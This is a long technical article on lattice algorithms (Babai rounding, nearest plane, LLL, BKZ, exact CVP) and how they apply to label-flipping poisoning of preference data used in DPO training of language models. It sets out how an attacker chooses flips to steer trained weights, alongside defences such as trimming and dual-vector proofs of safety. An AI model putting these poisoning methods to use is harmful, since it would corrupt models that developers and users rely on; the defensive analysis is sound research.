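Song's exponent can hardly be raised any further. In 2005 Aharonov and Regev proved that, for some constant C, both yes and no answers to GapCVP with factor C√n have short proofs. A nearby lattice point proves that the target is close to the lattice, but it is harder to prove that the target is far from every lattice point.

A dual vector, which has a whole-number dot product with every lattice point, can prove a lower bound on a target's distance from the lattice. For the lattice generated by (2, 0) and (1, 2), w = (1/2, −1/4) is a dual vector, because its dot products with the two basis vectors are 1 and 0. Its dot product with the target (1, 0) is 1/2. For any lattice point v, the dot product of w with (1, 0) − v is therefore 1/2 minus a whole number, which is at least 1/2 in absolute value. Since w has length about 0.56, the distance from the target to v is at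 least 0.5/0.56, or about 0.89, and the true distance to the lattice is 1. Anyone can check this bound in a few lines without searching through lattice points. Aharonov and Regev's proofs combine many dual vectors.

The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If an NP-hard problem were in coNP, NP would equal coNP, and every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Most researchers consider this about as unlikely as P = NP. As Song points out, NP-hardness therefore cannot extend from n^(1/2−ε) to C√n unless NP = coNP.

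Known polynomial-time algorithms fall far short of this barrier. In *That IACR preprint*, Aaronson (2024) wrote that the best factor they were known to achieve for the shortest vector problem, the task of finding the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, was exponential in n. The guarantees for CVP are similar. For factors between √n and exponential, there is no proof of NP-hardness and no known fast algorithm. Lattice cryptography relies on problems in this range, so its security rests on decades of failed attempts to solve them, not on NP-hardness.

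### Two assumptions that failed in 2026

Some hardness results rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, states roughly that no algorithm for satisfiability is much faster than trying every combination. *Fine-grained hardness of CVP(P)* (Aggarwal, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) proves that, if SETH holds, no algorithm solves CVP in the L1 norm in time 2^((1−ε)n) for any ε > 0. The theorem also covers many other norms, but not the Euclidean norm.

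In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and therefore SETH, so these lower bounds rest on a false premise. The refutation doesn't give attackers a faster program. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The NP-hardness results in this section still stand because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

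At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a set of papers on lattice cryptography. The best known gives a quantum algorithm for some module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices. Some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for those systems. There is no reason to expect an effect matrix computed from training data to have the special structure, so the quantum algorithm does not help an attacker flip labels.

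Even for module lattices, the speed-up appears only at extremely large sizes. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the structured components in standard encryption schemes have sizes of 256 to 1,024, far too small for the algorithm to be any faster. The review group estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

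### From hard problems to safe systems

To conclude from the hardness of CVP that a particular system is safe from integer attacks, a defender needs at least four premises:

- Hard closest vector problems can arise as attacks of this kind.
- The data or weights under attack give rise to one of the hard problems.
- The problem is too large for an exhaustive search.
- The attacker needs the best attack, or one close to it.

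Writing an attack as a CVP shows that the attack is no harder than CVP. This does not establish the first premise, because the defender needs to know that the attack can be as hard as CVP. When the attacker changes the pixels themselves, rounding solves the problem immediately. Label flipping can be hard, because if flipping label i changes some total by aᵢ and the attacker must change that total by exactly s, the attacker faces a subset-sum problem.

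This example also shows that a box constraint can make approximation harder. Without the box, finding an exact solution would be easy. Suppose instead that each label can flip at most once and that some set of flips hits s exactly. The smallest residual is then 0, so an algorithm with any approximation factor must also return 0. Approximating the smallest residual within any factor is therefore NP-hard, and the √n barrier does not apply.

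NP-hard problems can have easy instances, so a defender has to show that the instance the attacker faces is hard. Suppose an attacker can flip 100 labels, each of which moves a single total by a whole number from 1 to 1,000. There are at most 100,001 possible totals, far fewer than there are sets of flips. The attacker can go through the labels one by one and keep a table of the totals reached so far, with one set of flips that produces each total. This takes about ten million steps and finds an exact solution whenever there is one. If each flip instead changes six such totals at once, the same table could need 10³⁰ entries, which is too many to store, though other methods may still work.

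Cryptographers have the same difficulty and deal with it by choosing their instances. They draw lattices at random from carefully studied families, and for some of these they can prove that solving random instances is as hard as approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case. They then pick a size at which the best known attacks need too much computation. A company that collects preference data does none of this. Its effect matrix depends on which answers people happened to compare, and there is no similar proof that the resulting problem is hard.

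Small problems are easy to solve even though CVP is hard in general. With 20 labels there are 1,048,576 sets of flips, and a computer can try them all in moments. A tight limit on the number of flips also shrinks the search. An attacker who can flip only three labels out of 1,000 has about 166 million sets of three to check. For any fixed number of unknowns, exact CVP takes only polynomial time, although the running time rises steeply with that number. Hardness matters more for an attacker who must combine hundreds of changes.

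**Good enough attacks.** Approximation factors compare an attack's residual with the smallest possible one, but an attacker usually needs only a residual below some tolerance. If the closest lattice point is 0.01 from the target and any residual up to 1 is acceptable, an approximation factor of 100 is enough. For a lattice of rank n = 400, √n is only 20, and the NP-hardness results don't cover a factor as large as 100.

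The difference can be large even when the best residual is 0. In the subset-sum example with a single total, approximating the smallest residual within any factor is NP-hard. But if an exact solution exists, a fast algorithm can find a set of flips whose total is within 1% of s. An attacker who wants to move a model's behaviour in some direction will often accept 99% of the intended effect.

**Many solutions.** Attackers need only one good attack, and there may be an enormous number. With 100 labels and a single total to match, there are on average more than 10²⁵ sets of flips for each possible total. With six totals, the average falls to about one. Real sums bunch towards the middle of the range, so extreme targets have far fewer solutions than the average. The number of solutions depends on how many labels the attacker can flip for each total that has to match. Having many solutions gives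 a partial search a better chance, though it doesn't guarantee that any of them is easy to find. Attackers who would accept any of several corrupted models can also try several targets, and only one of them has to be easy.

### Can a defender rely on hardness?

On this evidence, a defender cannot treat the NP-hardness of CVP as protection. Assuming P ≠ NP, it shows at most that no fast algorithm finds the best integer attack on every system. A defender would also need evidence that the particular family of instances is hard, and instances large enough that even crude approximations take a lot of computation. Even then, an attacker could use another kind of attack.

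Hardness is also a problem for the defender, because a fast attack algorithm that finds nothing may have missed an attack that exists. For a problem as general as label flipping, proving that no attack exists can also be hard. Unless NP = coNP, some safe datasets have no short proof of safety.

Dual vectors offer a more reliable defence when the margin of safety is large. If w has a whole-number dot product with every column of the effect matrix, the calculation above gives a lower bound on the residual of every integer attack. The bound also covers attacks with a box constraint, since these use only some of the lattice points. Aharonov and Regev's theorem guarantees that a short proof of safety exists whenever the distance to the closest lattice point is more than C√n times the attacker's tolerance, or 20C times for a lattice of rank 400. However, the theorem gives no fast way to find the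 proof. A useful w has to be short, and the vectors with whole-number dot products themselves form a lattice, so the defender has to search that lattice for short vectors.

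## The textbook lattice algorithms: rounding, nearest plane and basis reduction

An attacker looking for a close lattice point and a defender looking for a short dual vector can use the same software, most of which builds on work from the 1980s. In 1982 Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published their basis reduction algorithm (LLL), which improves a lattice basis. In 1986 László Babai gave two methods that use a basis to find a lattice point near a target, and a better basis tends to give a closer point.

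The basis (5, 2), (7, 3) and the target (0.4, 0.4) from the background section illustrate all three algorithms. The lattice consists of all integer points in the plane, and the closest one to the target is the origin, 0.57 away.

### Babai's rounding

Rounding has three steps:

1. Write the target as a combination of the basis vectors with real coefficients, by solving a system of linear equations.
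2. Round each coefficient to the nearest whole number.
3. Return the lattice point with the rounded coefficients.

In the example, the coefficients −1.6 and 1.2 round to −2 and 1, which gives the point (−3, −1), 3.68 from the target.

The difference between the target and the rounded answer is always a combination of the basis vectors with coefficients between −½ and ½. If the basis vectors are perpendicular, rounding solves CVP exactly, for the same reason as with pixels. If the vectors are long and nearly parallel, the difference can be large. In an example from the textbook chapter *Lattices and Cryptography*, the target is (53172, 81743). Rounding finds a lattice point 76 away with the basis (137, 312), (215, −187), but one 3,308 away with another basis of the same lattice. According to the chapter, examples in two to five dimensions understate the difficulty, which gets much worse as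 the dimension grows.

### Gram–Schmidt and the nearest plane algorithm

Rounding adjusts each coefficient without accounting for changes to the others. In the example, it lowers the coefficient of (7, 3) from 1.2 to 1. Since (5, 2) points in almost the same direction, its best coefficient then rises from −1.6 to about −1.3, which rounds to −1 instead of −2. Babai's second method, the nearest plane algorithm, makes this correction by fixing one coefficient at a time and updating the target before choosing the next.

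It first needs the Gram–Schmidt vectors of the basis. The first one, b₁*, is b₁ itself. Each later one is what remains of bᵢ after removing its components along the earlier ones:

bᵢ* = bᵢ − μᵢ₁b₁* − … − μᵢ,ᵢ₋₁bᵢ₋₁*, where μᵢⱼ = ⟨bᵢ, bⱼ*⟩ / ⟨bⱼ*, bⱼ*⟩

and ⟨x, y⟩ is the dot product. The Gram–Schmidt vectors are perpendicular to one another, but they are usually not lattice points. In the example, b₁* = (5, 2) and μ₂₁ = 41/29, or about 1.41, so b₂* = (−2/29, 5/29). Its length is only 0.19, because (7, 3) points almost along (5, 2).

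This length has a geometric meaning. All lattice points with the same coefficient of b₂ lie on one line parallel to b₁, and neighbouring lines are 0.19 apart. In n dimensions the lines become hyperplanes, and the distance between them is the length of bₙ*. The algorithm picks the hyperplane nearest to the target and then repeats the search inside it, where the problem has one dimension fewer:

1. Set s equal to the target t.
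2. For i = n, n − 1, …, 1, round ⟨s, bᵢ*⟩ / ⟨bᵢ*, bᵢ*⟩ to the nearest whole number c, and subtract c·bᵢ from s.
3. Return t − s.

For b₂ the quotient is 1.2, so c = 1 and s becomes (0.4, 0.4) − (7, 3) = (−6.6, −2.6). For b₁ the quotient is −38.2/29 ≈ −1.32, so c = −1. The answer is (7, 3) − (5, 2) = (2, 1), at a distance of 1.71 from the target.

Nearest plane does better than rounding here but still returns the wrong point. The point (2, 1) lies on the line nearest to the target, only 0.04 away, but lattice points on that line are 5.39 apart. The origin lies on a line 0.22 away, which the algorithm has already ruled out. The result also depends on the order of the basis vectors. If (7, 3) comes first and (5, 2) second, nearest plane returns (−3, −1), the same point as rounding.

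Galbraith (2012), in *Algorithms for the Closest and Shortest Vector Problems*, a textbook chapter that covers both methods with proofs and exercises, describes their answers geometrically. Draw a box centred on the target, with sides parallel to the Gram–Schmidt vectors and equal to them in length. Apart from ties, exactly one lattice point lies inside, and nearest plane returns it. Its distance from the target is therefore at most half the diagonal of the box,

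½·√(‖b₁*‖² + … + ‖bₙ*‖²).

In the example the box is 5.39 long and 0.19 wide, so the answer can be up to 2.69 away from the target. Rounding works the same way, but with a parallelogram whose sides are the basis vectors. Both shapes have area 1, but neither looks much like the unit square of points that are closer to the origin than to any other lattice point. The area each shape shares with that square is the fraction of random targets for which the method finds the closest lattice point, which is one in five for nearest plane and one in seven for rounding.

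Radio receivers use both methods to decode signals. Radio engineers call rounding "zero forcing" and nearest plane "successive interference cancellation". GPTQ, a method for quantising language models, also follows the nearest-plane procedure.

### LLL basis reduction

The product of the Gram–Schmidt lengths is the same for every basis of a lattice. In the example it is 5.39 × 0.186 = 1. A new basis therefore can't shorten all of them, but it can make them more equal, which turns the long, thin box into something closer to a cube. LLL does this until the basis meets two conditions:

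- **Size reduction:** every μᵢⱼ lies between −½ and ½, so no basis vector has a large component along an earlier Gram–Schmidt vector.
- **The Lovász condition:** ‖bₖ*‖² ≥ (δ − μ²ₖ,ₖ₋₁)·‖bₖ₋₁*‖² for every k from 2 to n, so no Gram–Schmidt vector is much shorter than the one before it.

The parameter δ lies between ¼ and 1, and the usual textbook choice is ¾. The algorithm starts at k = 2 and repeats two steps:

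1. Size-reduce bₖ by subtracting whole-number multiples of the earlier basis vectors from it.
2. Check the Lovász condition for k. If it holds, move on to k + 1. If it fails, swap bₖ with bₖ₋₁ and go back to k − 1, or stay at 2.

The algorithm stops when k exceeds n. Both steps produce another basis of the same lattice, because integer operations can undo them.

For two vectors, the Lovász condition just means that the squared length of the second is at least δ times that of the first. With δ = ¾, LLL transforms the example as follows:

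- Since μ₂₁ is about 1.41, subtract (5, 2) once from (7, 3), which leaves (2, 1). Its squared length is 5, less than ¾ of 29, so swap.
- The basis is now (2, 1), (5, 2), with μ₂₁ = 2.4. Subtract (2, 1) twice from (5, 2), which leaves (1, 0). Its squared length is 1, less than ¾ of 5, so swap again.
- The basis is now (1, 0), (2, 1), with μ₂₁ = 2. Subtract (1, 0) twice from (2, 1), which leaves (0, 1). Its squared length is 1, more than ¾ of 1, so stop.

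The result is the basis (1, 0), (0, 1). Each swap reduced the squared length of the first vector by more than a quarter, from 29 to 5 and then to 1. A positive whole number can't keep shrinking, so the algorithm must stop. In n dimensions, a similar argument about a product of Gram–Schmidt lengths shows that LLL takes polynomial time for any fixed δ below 1. Peikert's lecture notes *SVP, Gram-Schmidt, LLL* (2013) cover the subject.

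In the new basis the target has coefficients 0.4 and 0.4, and both of Babai's methods return the origin.

| Method | Basis | Answer | Distance | Random targets solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | (5, 2), (7, 3) | (−3, −1) | 3.68 | 1 in 7 |
| Nearest plane | (5, 2), (7, 3) | (2, 1) | 1.71 | 1 in 5 |
| Either | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.57 | All |

### The worst-case guarantee

In two dimensions LLL can find a perfect basis for this lattice. In high dimensions it usually can't, and there nearest plane returns only an approximate answer. Ren, Binder and Kosaian (2025), in *Babai’s Nearest Plane Algorithm*, give a computer-checked proof of how bad this answer can be. Let α be a number such that ‖bᵢ*‖² is at most α·‖bᵢ₊₁*‖² for every i. Then the approximation factor is at most √n·α^(n/2). In a basis reduced by LLL, the square of each μ is at most ¼, so the Lovász condition gives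 α = 1/(δ − ¼). The factor is therefore at most

√n·(δ − ¼)^(−n/2).

For δ = ¾ and n = 50, the theorem's approximation factor is √50 × 2²⁵, or about 2.4 × 10⁸. If the closest lattice point is 1 away from the target, nearest plane could return a point about 240 million away without violating the theorem.

Regev (2004) proves a slightly better bound, 2^(n/2), in the lecture notes *CVP Algorithm*. If the first hyperplane that the algorithm picks contains the closest lattice point, the algorithm has made no mistake so far, and the same argument applies inside the hyperplane. Otherwise, the closest point lies on another hyperplane and is at least ½‖bₙ*‖ from the target. In a reduced basis, no Gram–Schmidt vector is more than 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as bₙ*, and adding up the sides of the box shows that the algorithm's answer is at most 2^(n/2)·½‖bₙ*‖ from the target. So the answer is never more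 than 2^(n/2) times as far from the target as the closest point is.

The bound depends strongly on δ:

| Method | Proven factor | Value for n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, δ = ¾ | 1 + 2n·(9/2)^(n/2) | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Nearest plane, δ = ¾ | 2^(n/2) | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| Nearest plane, δ ≈ 0.957 | 1.6 × 2^(n/4) | 9,300 |
| Nearest plane, δ close to 1 | 2·(2/√3)ⁿ | 2,700 |

The first three bounds are in Galbraith's chapter and the last is in Regev's notes.

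Binder, Ren and Kosaian, in *Formalizing the Hidden Number Problem in Isabelle/HOL*, use the computer-checked theorem to verify a cryptographic proof that an attacker can recover a secret number from partial leaks. Their version of the theorem covers only lattices with as many basis vectors as dimensions. Effect matrices are rarely square, so an attacker who wants a guarantee would need the more general textbook theorems.

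### Why typical results are far better

Most of the gap between the guarantee and practice comes from LLL, which produces much better bases than its two conditions require. Basis quality is usually measured by the length of the first vector after scaling the lattice to volume 1, where the volume is the product of the Gram–Schmidt lengths. *A physical study of the LLL algorithm* (Ding, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the proven limit on this length in dimension n is about 1.075ⁿ for the strictest setting of δ, but that in experiments the length is almost always about 1.02ⁿ, however the input is generated. In dimension 300, the limit is about two billion and the typical length is a few hundred.

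In a lattice of volume 1, a first basis vector of length 1.02ⁿ corresponds roughly to Gram–Schmidt lengths that shrink by about 4% at each step. In dimension 50, the longest is then about 7 times the shortest, whereas the worst case for δ = ¾ allows a ratio of 24 million. With these lengths, nearest plane's typical error for a random target is about 2.7. In a random lattice of the same volume, the closest point is typically about √(n/2πe) away, which is 1.7 for n = 50. Nearest plane's error should therefore be about 1.6 times the distance to the closest point, rather than the worst-case factor of 2.4 × 10⁸.

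This estimate assumes a random lattice and a random target. An attacker's effect matrix is neither random nor designed to be difficult, so the only way to find out how well LLL reduces it is to run LLL and look at the resulting Gram–Schmidt lengths. These lengths can also confirm an answer, because a lattice point less than half the shortest Gram–Schmidt length away from the target is the closest one.

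The attacker does not need a good basis if the columns of the effect matrix are linearly independent and some integer attack hits the target exactly. The real coefficients are then whole numbers, so both of Babai's methods find the attack in any basis, as does ordinary linear algebra. Basis reduction helps when the best attack leaves a residual.

Nobody has proved why LLL performs so well. Almost every lattice has many reduced bases, and nearly all of them are close to the worst case, so LLL must somehow avoid them. Ding and colleagues compare the algorithm to a sandpile. Each pair of neighbouring Gram–Schmidt vectors is a pile whose height is the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. When a pile is too high, LLL swaps the two vectors, which lowers the pile and raises its neighbours. Ding and colleagues ran LLL and a random sandpile model 5,000 times each in dimensions 80, 100 and 120,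 and the average results were nearly indistinguishable. They also proved that the average outcome of a simpler sandpile model is better than the worst case in every large enough dimension. From data up to dimension 300, they estimate that the base of 1.02 approaches about 1.0227 as n grows, so LLL's good performance does not seem to be limited to small dimensions.

### Stronger tools and their costs

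**Block reduction.** LLL compares only neighbouring pairs of vectors, while block Korkine–Zolotarev reduction (BKZ) works on blocks of β consecutive vectors. In each block, BKZ removes the components along earlier basis vectors, finds a shortest vector in what remains, and moves it to the front. The lecture slides *Lattice Reduction* explain that larger blocks give better bases but take longer, and that β = n solves the shortest vector problem exactly. With the known algorithms, each search inside a block takes time exponential in β. An attacker can choose β to suit the available computing time, then run nearest plane on the reduced basis.

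**Enumeration.** Nearest plane picks one hyperplane at each step. Enumeration, which radio engineers call sphere decoding, tries every hyperplane that could contain a point closer than the best one so far. In the example, nearest plane on the original basis finds a point 1.71 from the target. The lines are 0.19 apart, so any point at least as close must have a coefficient of (7, 3) between −8 and 10, which leaves 19 lines to search. On the reduced basis, nearest plane finds a point 0.57 from the target, and only one line is close enough to contain a closer point. Enumeration is therefore much faster after basis reduction.

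Enumeration always finds the closest point and needs little memory, but its running time is exponential or worse. The best bound for CVP in the literature before 2010 was roughly n^(n/2), which is 3 × 10⁴² for n = 50. Practical programs prune the search by skipping branches that are unlikely to contain the answer. This saves much time but no longer guarantees finding the closest point. Galbraith derives the search limits for each coefficient.

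Ravi Kannan's embedding turns CVP into the problem of finding a short vector, so LLL or BKZ can be used directly. It gives every basis vector an extra coordinate of 0 and adds the target t as a new basis vector with an extra coordinate h. If v is a lattice point close to t, then (t − v, h) is a short vector of the larger lattice. In the example, h = 0.5 makes (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) the shortest nonzero vector. Subtracting its first two entries from the target gives the closest lattice point, which is the origin.

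The choice of h matters. If h = 0.1, then twice the target minus (1, 1) gives (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2), which is shorter than the vector we want but useless because it involves two copies of the target. If h = 2, the vector (1, 0, 0) is shorter but doesn't involve the target. Galbraith proves that the method works if the target's distance to the lattice is less than half the length of the shortest nonzero lattice vector, h equals that distance, and one can find a shortest vector of the larger lattice. There is no such guarantee with LLL. If h is as large as the longest basis vector, LLL gives the same answer as nearest plane on the reduced basis.

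**Exact algorithms.** Babai's original paper, *On Lovasz' Lattice Reduction and the Nearest Lattice Point Problem*, credits Kannan with an exact algorithm that takes n^(cn) operations in n dimensions, for some constant c. *A Deterministic Single Exponential Time Algorithm for Most Lattice Problems* (Micciancio and Voulgaris, 2010) reduced this to about 2^(2n) time and 2ⁿ memory. Its algorithm first computes the Voronoi cell of the lattice, the region of points closer to the origin than to any other lattice point. The cell has up to 2·(2ⁿ − 1) faces, each corresponding to a lattice vector. The algorithm then subtracts such vectors from the target, one at a time, until the result lies in the cell. The sum of the subtracted vectors is the lattice point closest to the original target.

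In the example, the cell is a unit square whose faces correspond to the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Nearest plane returns (2, 1), and subtracting this from the target leaves (−1.6, −0.6). Adding (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) once gives (0.4, 0.4), which is inside the square, so the closest lattice point is the origin. *Lattice Notes*, from a lecture course, also covers this method.

The exact algorithm is no use for label flipping, because an exhaustive search is faster. With 50 labels, 2^(2n) is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, while there are only 1.1 × 10¹⁵ sets of flips to try. Exhaustive search also enforces the limit of one flip per label, which the exact algorithm does not.

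### Basis reduction and the box constraint

All the algorithms so far assume that the coefficients can be any whole numbers. Most attackers must keep each coefficient within fixed bounds (a box constraint), and basis reduction makes this constraint much harder to satisfy.

Suppose (5, 2) and (7, 3) are the effects of two changes, A and B, and the attacker can make each change at most once. There are only four possible attacks, with the effects (0, 0), (5, 2), (7, 3) and (12, 5). In the original basis the constraint is simple: z₁ and z₂ must each be 0 or 1. In the reduced basis the coefficients are w₁ = 5z₁ + 7z₂ and w₂ = 2z₁ + 3z₂, so the same constraint becomes

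0 ≤ 3w₁ − 7w₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ −2w₁ + 5w₂ ≤ 1.

This is a long, thin parallelogram. The permitted values of w₁ depend on w₂, so rounding each coefficient separately can't keep the answer inside. Separate limits would have to allow w₁ from 0 to 12 and w₂ from 0 to 5. Only four of the 78 pairs within those limits are real attacks.

Let the target effect be (1.2, 0.9). On the reduced basis, both of Babai's methods return (1, 1), at a distance of 0.22. But (1, 1) = −4·(5, 2) + 3·(7, 3), so the attacker would have to make change A −4 times and change B three times. Clipping each coefficient to the nearest permitted value gives 0 and 1, which means making change B once. This leaves a residual of 6.17, compared with 1.5 if the attacker makes no changes.

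Researchers in radio communication have already studied this problem. In a multiple-antenna (MIMO) system, several antennas transmit at once and each receiving antenna picks up a mixture of their signals. Each transmitted value comes from a short list, so the receiver must solve a CVP with a box constraint. Studer, Seethaler and Bölcskei (2008), in *Finite Lattice-Size Effects in MIMO Detection*, point out that basis reduction applies only to infinite lattices, since two bases of the same lattice generally give different sets of points once the coefficients have limits. They simulated a system with four antennas at each end over 640,000 random channels. The receiver reduced the basis and then found the closest point of the infinite lattice exactly. When it treated every answer outside the box as an error, it needed about 3 decibels more signal power, or twice as much, to match the error rate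 of an exact search inside the box. Clipping those answers to the box reduced the gap only to 2.5 decibels.

A third repair was to look for the point in the box closest to the invalid answer. This gave almost the best possible error rate, but it required solving a CVP with a box constraint, which the receiver was designed to avoid. Studer and colleagues concluded that if the best answer is required, the receiver may as well search the box directly, and that basis reduction is better suited to fast, approximate methods.

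### Keeping the original basis

The alternative is to keep the basis unchanged and adapt Babai's method to the box. *Success probability of the Babai estimators for box-constrained integer linear models* (Wen and Chang, 2014) describes a version of nearest plane that rounds each coefficient to the nearest permitted value before moving to the next. Later coefficients can then compensate for the limits on earlier ones, which is not possible when clipping at the end.

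Wen and Chang calculate how often each version recovers a hidden integer vector from a noisy measurement. Suppose the ordinary version gets each coefficient right with probability 0.9, given that the previous ones are right. With 50 coefficients, it recovers the whole vector 0.5% of the time. If the hidden values are random zeros and ones, half of the errors fall outside the box, and the version that respects the box corrects them by rounding to a permitted value. This raises the probability for each coefficient to 0.95 and for the whole vector to 7.7%.

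Nearest plane still performs badly if the original basis is bad. For the target (1.2, 0.9), the unrounded coefficient of (7, 3) is 2.1, which the algorithm rounds to 1, the nearest permitted value. It then computes −1.14 for (5, 2) and rounds that to 0. This selects only change B and leaves the same residual as before, 6.17.

Reordering the basis vectors is a harmless way to improve the basis, since it only reorders the limits. LLL without size reduction, which Wen and Chang call LLL-P, does only this. They prove that LLL-P increases the chance of recovering the hidden vector when the noise is small, but decreases it when the noise is large. In the example, LLL-P would not swap the vectors, because (7, 3) is already longer than (5, 2). But with the opposite order, nearest plane chooses 0 for (5, 2), then 0 for (7, 3), and finds the best attack. *Reduction in Solving Some Integer Least Squares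 Problems* (2011) describes a rule that also takes the target and the box into account. For each vector, the rule multiplies the gap between the unrounded coefficient and a permitted value by the distance between hyperplanes, and it puts the vector with the largest product last. In the example, this rule picks the order that finds the best attack.

The same procedure can include a penalty λ for each change the attacker makes. *Success probability of the L₀-regularized box-constrained Babai point* (Chang and Xu, 2024) compares two options at each step, the nearest permitted value and zero. Suppose the hyperplanes are 2 apart and the unrounded coefficient is 0.8. Choosing 1 adds 2² × 0.2² + λ = 0.16 + λ to the objective, and choosing 0 adds 2² × 0.8² = 2.56, so the attacker makes the change only if λ is below 2.4. Chang and Xu also reorder the columns but leave out size reduction, for the same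 reason as Wen and Chang.

Enumeration can also stay within the box if it works in the original basis, where it skips values outside the limits. *Multilevel MIMO Detection with Deep Learning* (2018) notes that this stops working after basis reduction. Linear inequalities can still describe the skewed box exactly. Lenstra's algorithm for integer programming combines such constraints with basis reduction, but its running time rises steeply with the number of unknowns.

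Results from radio carry over to attacks only in part. In radio, the transmitter sent a valid vector, so a good answer exists, while an attacker may have no good option. The receiver's matrix also has linearly independent columns in these studies. If an effect matrix has more columns than rows, some Gram–Schmidt vectors are zero, and nearest plane would divide by zero.

Yang and colleagues consider plain LLL with nearest plane for flipping preference labels but reject it because it does not account for the 0/1 limit or the aim of flipping few labels. Their penalty coordinates are meant to correct both faults.

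## Flipping preference labels as a lattice problem

Yang and colleagues formulate an attack on preference data as a search for a nearby lattice point. This approach depends on how developers train language models on human preferences.

### Learning from preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call this assignment a policy and write π(a|s) for the probability of answer a to prompt s. To improve the policy, a developer collects comparisons, each with a prompt s, two answers a and b, and a label o, which is +1 if a person preferred a and −1 if they preferred b.

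The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to describe preference labels, assigns each answer a hidden reward r(s, a). A person prefers a to b with probability σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the sigmoid function. If a's reward is 2 higher than b's, the person prefers a about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. The developer first fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the policy to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, which is usually the model before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and μ, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

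*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that needs no separate reward model. For any reward function, the best policy in the second stage is

π(a|s) = μ(a|s)·exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β·log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) + β·log Z(s).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(s) cancels. The developer can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons. Each one contributes the loss

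−log σ(o·u), where u = β·[log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) − log(π(b|s)/μ(b|s))].

This loss is small if training has raised the preferred answer's probability more than the other answer's. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable in training.

### Why a flip has a constant effect

Yang and colleagues study DPO for log-linear policies, which Nika, Nöther and colleagues define in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025). Each prompt s and answer a have a fixed feature vector ψ(s, a) with d entries and norm at most 1. A policy with weight vector θ gives answer a a probability π(a|s) proportional to exp(ψ(s, a)·θ). The features can come from a language model whose own weights stay fixed.

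If the reference policy has the same form, with weights θ_μ, the normalising constants cancel again and

u = β·(ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b))·(θ − θ_μ).

So u is a linear function of the weights. Suppose the label is +1. Flipping it changes the loss from −log σ(u) to −log σ(−u), and the difference is

log(1 + eᵘ) − log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) = u.

If the label is −1, the difference is −u. In both cases, the flip adds a linear function of θ to the training loss. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the flip shifts the gradient by the constant vector

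v = o·β·(ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b)).

For instance, let β = 0.5 and o = +1, and let the two answers have the features (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5). Then v = 0.5·(0.6, −0.4) = (0.3, −0.2). If θ = θ_μ, the comparison contributes (−0.15, 0.10) to the gradient before the flip and (0.15, −0.10) after it. If θ − θ_μ = (5, 0), it contributes about (−0.055, 0.036) before and (0.245, −0.164) after. The contributions depend on the weights, but the flip adds v = (0.3, −0.2) to the gradient in both cases.

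Now suppose the attacker wants training to produce the weights θ†. Yang and colleagues add the term (m/2)·‖θ − θ_μ‖² to the training loss, with m > 0, which ensures that the loss has a single minimum. Let g† be the gradient of the unpoisoned loss at θ†, and let the columns of V be the shifts v₁, …, vₙ. If x is the list of zeros and ones that marks the flipped labels, the poisoned loss has the gradient g† + Vx at θ†. Training ends exactly at θ† if this gradient is zero, so the attacker has to

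minimise the number of flips subject to Vx = −g†, with every xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

In the notation of the earlier sections, the target effect is t = −g†.

This formula gives a lower bound on the number of flips. The difference between two feature vectors of length at most 1 has length at most 2, so no column of V is longer than 2β, and an exact attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 10, it needs at least 50 flips.

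Nika and colleagues assume that an attacker who can add comparisons can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, and so can choose the columns. An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the columns in the dataset and may be unable to reach some targets.

Constant columns are useful to defenders too. The length of vᵢ doesn't depend on which way the label points, so a defender can compute it from data that may already be poisoned. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes discarding the K comparisons with the longest columns, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. In a test on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, trimming reduced the KL divergence from the unpoisoned policy from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker had flipped the labels with the longest columns.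 Against a greedy attack aimed at a particular target, trimming raised the divergence from 0.289 to 0.335. It helped against that attack only when combined with a term that held the weights near the reference, and then it reduced the divergence only slightly, from 0.130 to 0.118. The effect of a set of flips depends on the directions of the columns as well as their lengths.

### From a small residual to a similar policy

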